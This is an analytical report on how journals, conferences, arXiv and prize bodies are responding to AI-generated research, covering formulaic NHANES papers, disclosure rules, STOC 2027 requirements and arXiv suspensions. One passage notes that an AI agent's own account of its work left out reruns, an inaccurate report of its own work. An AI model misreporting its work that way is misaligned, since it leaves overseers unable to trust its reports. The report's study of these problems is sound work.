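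Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Twenty-eight of the papers reported a significant link with depression, for factors ranging from vitamin C to dental health. Suchak and colleagues treated them as 28 tests on one dataset and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28, which is about 3.93, and divides by its rank. The link between depression and a measure of waist size had a p-value of 0.008, tied for 14th and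 15th place. At rank 15 the corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15, or 0.059, so the link is no longer significant. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the correction.

A link that fails the correction may still be real. But the correction counts only published tests, so it is too lenient if the authors tried other factors or ranges of years and didn't report them. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, 10 used only part of the available data. Two of these linked it to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. The ten survey cycles from 1999 to 2018 alone give 55 possible unbroken periods, and each is another chance of a significant result.

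Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to paying clients, explain much of the growth, but they didn't measure AI use. Chatbots can't have started the growth, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022. The share of papers whose main author worked in China also rose, from 2 of 25 before 2021 to 292 of 316 afterwards. The researchers suggest that publishing incentives there, or a few very productive groups, may be responsible. Whatever the cause, a person with ordinary statistical software can make the same mistake.

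### Stricter entry rules at journals

Byrne and Stender (2025) note in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts overwhelmed the review process at some journals. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers then announced that they would no longer consider studies based only on NHANES without additional research. Frontiers had published 22% of the 341 papers.

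Some journals have already tightened their rules for Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic variants as stand-ins for an exposure such as smoking. Researchers can now run such an analysis in minutes. *Expectations for Mendelian randomization research in PLOS One* explains that since April 2024 the journal has required a completed reporting checklist, and its staff reject papers that don't meet its technical criteria. The *European Journal of Epidemiology* also requires the checklist before review and asks authors to submit all their code, according to *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*. Authors can game a checklist, but comparing it with the paper often reveals serious problems. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* covers analyses of any large public dataset and is meant to prevent problems including duplicate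 publication and misuse of statistics.

These risk-based standards apply to methods that have produced many weak papers, and an editor can enforce them without knowing whether an AI system did the work. The NHANES rule is the least selective of them. Read literally, it could exclude a careful estimate of how common diabetes is in the United States, which is the kind of estimate the survey was designed to produce. Limiting the rule to papers that search for links between variables would cause fewer false rejections.

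### The worry about a monoculture

Papers that pass every statistical test can still narrow a field of research. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI could create a monoculture of science. Like a farm that grows only one crop, such a science could be productive but vulnerable. iHLS's *Can AI Replace Scientists?* summarises some roles that scientists imagine for AI, such as an "Oracle" that reads the literature and generates hypotheses, or a source of simulated data. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists will come to prefer the questions and methods that suit these tools, and then mistake the part of a subject that AI can study for the whole of it. They also fear that people will treat AI as neutral and see less need for researchers with different backgrounds.

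The NHANES papers resemble a monoculture, since most used the same kind of calculation on the same survey. They examined one factor at a time, even for conditions such as depression that people often treat as having many interacting causes. This doesn't prove that AI narrowed the research, because public data and pressure to publish could have had the same effect.

A monoculture is a good reason to fund unusual questions and methods, but not to demand more certainty from a particular AI-generated result, because a field can be too narrow even if every paper in it is correct. Agreement within a monoculture does deserve less weight, since ten papers that reach the same conclusion from the same data with the same method provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, several AI reviewers with correlated errors add less than the same number of independent reviewers would.

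### Requirements that would improve human work too

Held-out data are data that nobody uses until the analysis is complete. In the earlier example, a program found 16 real links and 49 false ones. If researchers test all 65 again on new participants, about 13 real links and 2 or 3 false ones will pass, so the share of real links rises from 25% to about 84%. NHANES recruits new people for every cycle, so a later cycle can serve as the second sample. Retesting removes most chance findings, but it doesn't correct bias. If depression keeps people indoors and so lowers their vitamin D, the link will appear in every sample, even if low vitamin D never causes depression.

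Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data, so that nobody can choose them to fit the result. Eigner and colleagues recommend a similar step for automatic checks, freezing the list of claims before any tool runs. With a public dataset, an author could run the analysis first and register it afterwards. Registering the plan before new data are released would prevent this. For example, NHANES published its 2021–2023 data in September 2024, so a plan registered that August couldn't have depended on them. An AI system could register thousands of plans at once, so journals would also need to know how many the submitter had registered.

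Both requirements would improve human work just as much. People choose convenient subsets of their data and invent hypotheses after seeing the results, and this worried psychologists and medical researchers well before AI could write a paper. A journal that required new data only for AI-generated results would leave the same false links in papers by people.

Outside replication is also useful whether a person or a machine produced the original result, but it takes much more time and money. Repeating a clinical trial may take years, while another team can rerun a computer experiment in days. A journal could require replication only for results that other people are about to rely on, and accept an independent reanalysis where new measurements are too expensive. The second team should avoid using the same AI system for the analysis.

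Journals can most easily hold AI to a stricter standard by requiring full logs. The software that runs an agent can automatically record every command, failed run and discarded analysis, while a person would have to keep notes for months and would still forget things. The logs have to come from that software because the agent's own account may leave out reruns, as Sol's did. Human authors can still supply their code and a list of the analyses they tried. Someone has to read the logs, but a referee could start by counting how many times the agent ran the experiment that produced the main result.

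## What journals, preprint servers and prize bodies now require

Most journals that regulate AI ask authors to disclose how they used it and to take responsibility for the paper, which is much less than asking for a full log. A few institutions also ask for more evidence that a result is correct, some sign that its authors understand it, or fewer papers. AI prompted most of these rules, but several apply equally to authors who never use it.

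### Disclosure and responsibility

The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires authors in the society's journals to declare every use of AI, whether for ideas, calculations, proofs or improving the language, and to name the tool and describe what it did. They have to declare other mathematical software only if they used it for "substantial aspects" of the work. An author who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph therefore has to report it, but probably doesn't have to report testing a few small cases in an algebra program. The disclosure rule is stricter for AI, but it doesn't raise the standard of proof.

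The society also makes authors fully responsible for the paper and expects them to check it before submitting. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed already held authors responsible for correctness, so neither duty is new. The society won't accept an AI tool as an author because a tool can't be accountable for the work.

Publishers in other fields adopted much the same approach in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors both ruled out listing AI as an author and told people to disclose their use of it. *Nature* did the same. *Science* at first banned AI-written text, but by the end of the year it allowed such text with disclosure.

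FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, made the same change more recently. Its 2026 rules banned AI-generated text and allowed AI help only with tasks such as grammar and formatting, and only if disclosed. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it and remain responsible for the work, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026).

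*Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires authors submitting to the *American Journal of Political Science* to disclose AI use in the research as well as in the manuscript. Disclosure about the research is more useful to a referee, because an AI system that chose the sample or ran the regression is much more likely to have made the finding wrong than one that only corrected the grammar.

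None of these policies explains how much an author must understand to take responsibility. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argued that nobody could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. It added that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct. The statement is dated 20 November, the day before the Lean community certified the proof, and no refereed paper offers full certainty either. The point about responsibility is harder to answer. Under the London Mathematical Society's rule, Levent Alpöge could take responsibility for the theorem if running several kernels counts as checking a paper's accuracy. But if an author has to follow the argument, nobody could yet publish the proof in the society's journals.

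The society's rules for referees are much stricter than its rules for authors. Referees commit misconduct if they upload a manuscript to an AI tool, and they may use AI only to improve the wording of a finished report. The ban protects confidentiality, but it also prevents referees from using tools like Google's, which found about nine in ten of the proof errors in one test. Authors can still run such a check before they submit.

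### The Leiden Declaration

The American Mathematical Society's *Ethical Guidelines and AMS Journal Policies* include a statement on using AI in authoring. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* gives mathematicians a much broader set of recommendations. About 60 people attended the September 2025 conference that led to it, and a smaller working group then spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration when it was published on 2 June 2026, though no journal has to follow it. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, said that AI could be very helpful but that its benefits were getting small compared with "the huge mess around it" (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*).

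Much of the declaration restates authors' familiar duties to disclose their tools, credit earlier work, and remain responsible for correctness. It also makes a new recommendation on rigour, that mathematical organisations should require results from automated techniques to meet standards "that address the risks raised by those techniques".

The working group suggests some measures that might do this. Authors could be required to describe the central argument of a machine-generated proof in human terms, which would show a referee where to look. They could also be required to provide a formal proof "when appropriate", or to compare theoretical results with computed ones. Requiring an outside review before submission would move some of the work from journals to authors.

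Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis but no human description of the argument, and the declaration doesn't say whether either can substitute for the other. The risk of error doesn't justify an editor insisting on both.

The recommendation is only partly risk-based. Its requirements depend on a technique's risks but apply only to automated techniques. It therefore doesn't cover a 200-page human proof that nobody has read closely, even though such a proof also carries a high risk of error. The *Annals of Mathematics*' older rule for computer-assisted proofs has the same limit.

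The declaration describes AI as it stood in May 2026. The group worried about plausible but wrong arguments and about mistakes in translating between formal proofs and ordinary mathematics. AI systems have since produced far more correct proofs, but translation mistakes remain a concern because many papers in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean code.

### STOC 2027

STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, has changed its rules more than most. Its programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing the field. The committee expects more submissions than it can discuss properly, and more mediocre ones from people who don't know how high the conference's standards are. It also fears that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers, but it doesn't list an increase in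 wrong proofs among the problems.

Submissions to other conferences had already surged. SODA, which covers algorithms, received 50% more papers for 2027 than for 2026, and ITCS, another theory conference, received 66% more. At ICLR, the number rose from 20,000 to 60,000. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers.

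That is more than the committee forecast, even though each author could appear on at most five papers. The limit may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have come in without it. It mostly affects people who produce papers in bulk. STOC's call for papers requires all authors to be human, so a company submitting 722 manuscripts, the number OpenAI released in October, would need at least 145 people willing to be named as authors. The limit would do little about a thousand extra people who each submit one paper.

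The committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 if there had been 800 submissions. AAAI, a large AI conference, also limits submissions, though it lets each author submit ten papers to its main technical track.

Submissions to STOC are no longer anonymous, and authors must post them on arXiv before the deadline. The committee hopes this will discourage people from submitting rushed, unfinished drafts. Because the papers are already public, reviewers can also use AI without breaching confidentiality. The London Mathematical Society instead protects confidentiality by banning reviewers from using AI. Naming authors gives them a reason to be careful, but it also lets reviewers go easier on famous ones, as editors in Greiffenhagen's study admitted doing.

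The most unusual requirement comes from STOC, which asks for a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. The speaker must be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take between 555 and 833 hours for all 1,665 papers, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

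A correct and important theorem could therefore fail because nobody explained it well. That is reasonable for a conference, which is partly choosing speakers, but it would be a bad way for a journal to decide whether mathematicians can rely on a theorem. The test could also hurt nervous speakers, especially those without a co-author who could give the talk. And it may not catch everyone it should, because an author could learn an AI-written script.

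All authors have to make a video, whether or not they used AI. But the committee adds that reviewers may find the video particularly useful when they suspect that AI wrote a paper and that its authors don't understand it well enough. So reviewers may watch some authors' videos much more critically than others', based on a guess about whether AI wrote the paper.

The standard of proof is the same for everyone. Authors must give proofs that let readers fully verify the main claims, and the committee may reject a paper without a full review if the writing is too hard to follow. Authors must also disclose any substantive AI use, and reviews will include a section on how the reviewers used AI.

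The committee calls these policies experiments. FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, has not yet decided what to change. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is collecting views on the conference's review process and format until 4 January 2027.

### Suspensions from arXiv

arXiv doesn't referee papers, but volunteer moderators screen them, and the growing number of doubtful submissions has put a strain on them. As CERN Courier (2026) reports, authors who post unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gives the threshold as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover note from the AI system telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

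After the year, an author can ask to return. In some cases, arXiv will then accept the author's next few papers, typically three, only if they have passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference. It normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed.

CERN Courier describes arXiv's penalty for AI-fabricated references as enforcement of existing policies. Authors always had a duty to make sure that their references existed, but the penalty is specific to AI. Someone who made up a reference without AI wouldn't meet Sigurðsson's threshold and would instead fall under arXiv's general rules on misconduct.

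An invented reference might trigger the suspension even if the main theorem is true, and a false theorem won't trigger it if the references are accurate. Still, an invented reference is a good sign that nobody checked the paper carefully, and moderators can confirm it in minutes without understanding the mathematics.

Suspension from arXiv may also become a more serious penalty as other institutions come to rely on arXiv. STOC requires authors to post their papers there, so a suspended author would need the conference to make an exception.

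### The Clay Mathematics Institute's prizes

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets the conditions for the institute's million-dollar prizes. The rules date from September 2018, before AI systems could solve such problems. A solution must answer the official problem and appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must gain "general acceptance in the global mathematics community". To judge acceptance, the institute may consider what independent researchers publish about the solution, as well as conferences and awards. If it decides to go further, a committee of at least three people examines the solution.

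These conditions are much stricter than a journal's, and they apply to people and machines alike. The institute has good reason to be slow, because a mistaken award would be embarrassing and hard to reverse.

On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said more cautiously that the problem had "apparently been settled", and described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute was more definite about the Riemann hypothesis in its December update, which described the proof as "found and formally verified".

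Even so, the Riemann proof is far from meeting the rules. If a journal had published it on the day Alpöge announced it, the institute could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028. He released no readable paper, and it is hard to imagine a journal refereeing the 60,000 pages he expected a written version to need. The two-year wait would still apply, but the institute can relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, and the kernels' results would strongly support such advice.

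In December the Clay Mathematics Institute referred to a "required state of rigorous human understanding" and said that its rules depend on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The word "understanding" doesn't appear in the 2018 rules. When the institute wrote them, it had little need to mention understanding, because mathematicians could hardly have accepted a proof that no one understood. But they accepted the Riemann proof before they understood it.

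The institute has sole discretion over what counts as general acceptance, so it can require that mathematicians understand a proof. This needn't be a double standard, because a human proof that nobody else could follow would also fail to win the prize if other mathematicians declined to accept it. But the institute would be stricter with machine-generated proofs if it required understanding only for them.

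It is also unclear who would receive the money. The rules allow an award to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, and don't mention AI. The institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that others published earlier, and may include those people in the award. The institute may find this difficult to judge when the solution comes from an AI system that learned from much of the mathematical literature and can't reliably report where an idea came from.

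### Whether anyone can enforce these rules

The rules differ in how much an editor has to find out before enforcing them.

| Demand | Examples | Stricter for AI work? | What someone has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of AI use | London Mathematical Society, *American Journal of Political Science*, FAccT, STOC | Yes | Whether the authors used AI, and for what |
| Human authors who take responsibility | London Mathematical Society, FAccT, STOC | Barely, since authors were already responsible | Who the authors are |
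| Extra evidence of correctness | Leiden Declaration, as a recommendation | Yes | Whether an automated technique produced the result |
| A video by an author | STOC | No, though reviewers may watch more critically if they suspect AI | Whether an author can explain the paper |
| Two years and general acceptance | Clay Mathematics Institute | No, unless it asks for understanding only from AI work | Whether mathematicians accept the solution |
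| A limit on submissions | STOC, AAAI | No | How many papers name the same author |
| A year's suspension | arXiv | The penalty is, but the duty to check isn't | Whether the text contains unchecked AI output |

Finding out whether someone used AI is much harder for an editor than counting submissions or looking up a reference. In Broccoli's *Policies for Use of AI in Publications of the American Meteorological Society*, the society's publications commissioner says there is no reliable way to determine whether AI tools produced some or all of a manuscript. Sigurðsson adds that arXiv's tools for screening papers don't stay useful for long, because AI systems change and authors adapt to the checks.

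Journals therefore depend mostly on what authors tell them. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at all 152 new papers in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory categories from 14 to 18 September 2026. More than half, 85, had no statement about AI. Of the rest, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for other things such as language or figures, and 6 stated that the authors hadn't used it.

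Those 53 papers are 35% of the total. If all 85 papers without a statement had also used AI for the mathematics, the share would be 91%. The true figure could be anywhere in between, so a reader learns almost nothing from a missing statement. De Bie's sample covers only one week and two fields, but the same problem would arise wherever authors can leave out a statement.

De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. He had received 33 replies by the time he published his results. Several authors promised to add a statement, but some refused to name the model they had used. De Bie recommends naming the model, the theorems or sections it helped with, and what it did there. He also wants authors to disclose any money or early access they got from AI companies.

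Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that journals and conferences should urgently require this kind of detail. He served on the programme committee for SODA 2027, where at least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him (29%) were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. SODA received about 50% more papers than expected, so about a third of all submissions were beyond the expected number. He suspects that AI-written papers explain the increase, and the similarity of the two shares supports this, though 42 papers are a small sample.

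SODA already required authors to disclose AI use, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it rarely faced consequences, and few of those who tried to follow it gave enough detail to help a reviewer. One group admitted that AI had written their whole submission and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such a paper could get past referees, and planned to use the reviews to train their system.

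A more detailed rule would help reviewers when authors are honest, because a reviewer who knows that AI proved a particular lemma can check it first. It probably wouldn't have stopped that group. It also wouldn't have helped with another of Kretschmer's papers, which experts scored well after reading its polished opening pages, although the later proofs had no substance. SODA's reviewers only have to read the first ten pages, and STOC's 2027 rules guarantee a reading of only the first twelve. Catching a paper like that requires someone to read the proofs, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

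Some authors hide their AI use because they expect to pay for admitting it. RheumNow, a medical news site, reports in an article on *JAMA*'s updated AI guidance that disclosure rates are very low, and that some authors fear biased reviews. Suppose that getting a paper accepted is worth V to an author, and that disclosing AI use lowers the chance of acceptance by d. An author who hides it will get caught with probability q, at a cost of L. Hiding it pays off if

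dV > qL.

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 10 percentage points, and one in a hundred authors who hide it is caught. Authors then do better by disclosing only if the punishment is worse than losing ten accepted papers. Extra requirements that apply only to authors who admit using AI, even sensible ones, reduce the chance of acceptance further.

Journals could punish undisclosed AI use more harshly by retracting the paper. Sneha Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that COPE added it to its grounds for retraction in August 2025. Retraction may suit a data analysis that nobody can trust without knowing how the authors did it. Retracting a theorem with a valid formal proof could mislead readers, who usually take a retraction to mean that a result is unreliable. A published correction describing the AI use would address the dishonesty without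 suggesting that the theorem is false.

It would be more effective to reduce what honest authors lose when they disclose, for example by hiding disclosures from the people who score papers. If authors lose nothing by disclosing, even a small chance of getting caught makes honesty the better choice. Journals could also base their requirements on what they can see for themselves, as some already do for papers that search public datasets.

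Requiring a statement from everyone would help too. De Bie reports that Springer, one of the largest academic publishers, told the editors of a journal he serves on that all new submissions will need an AI statement by the end of 2026. STOC's committee suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI, even if the authors used none. An author who wants to hide AI use would then have to make a false statement rather than say nothing. Some people will be less willing to do that, and an editor who finds out can more easily treat it as misconduct.
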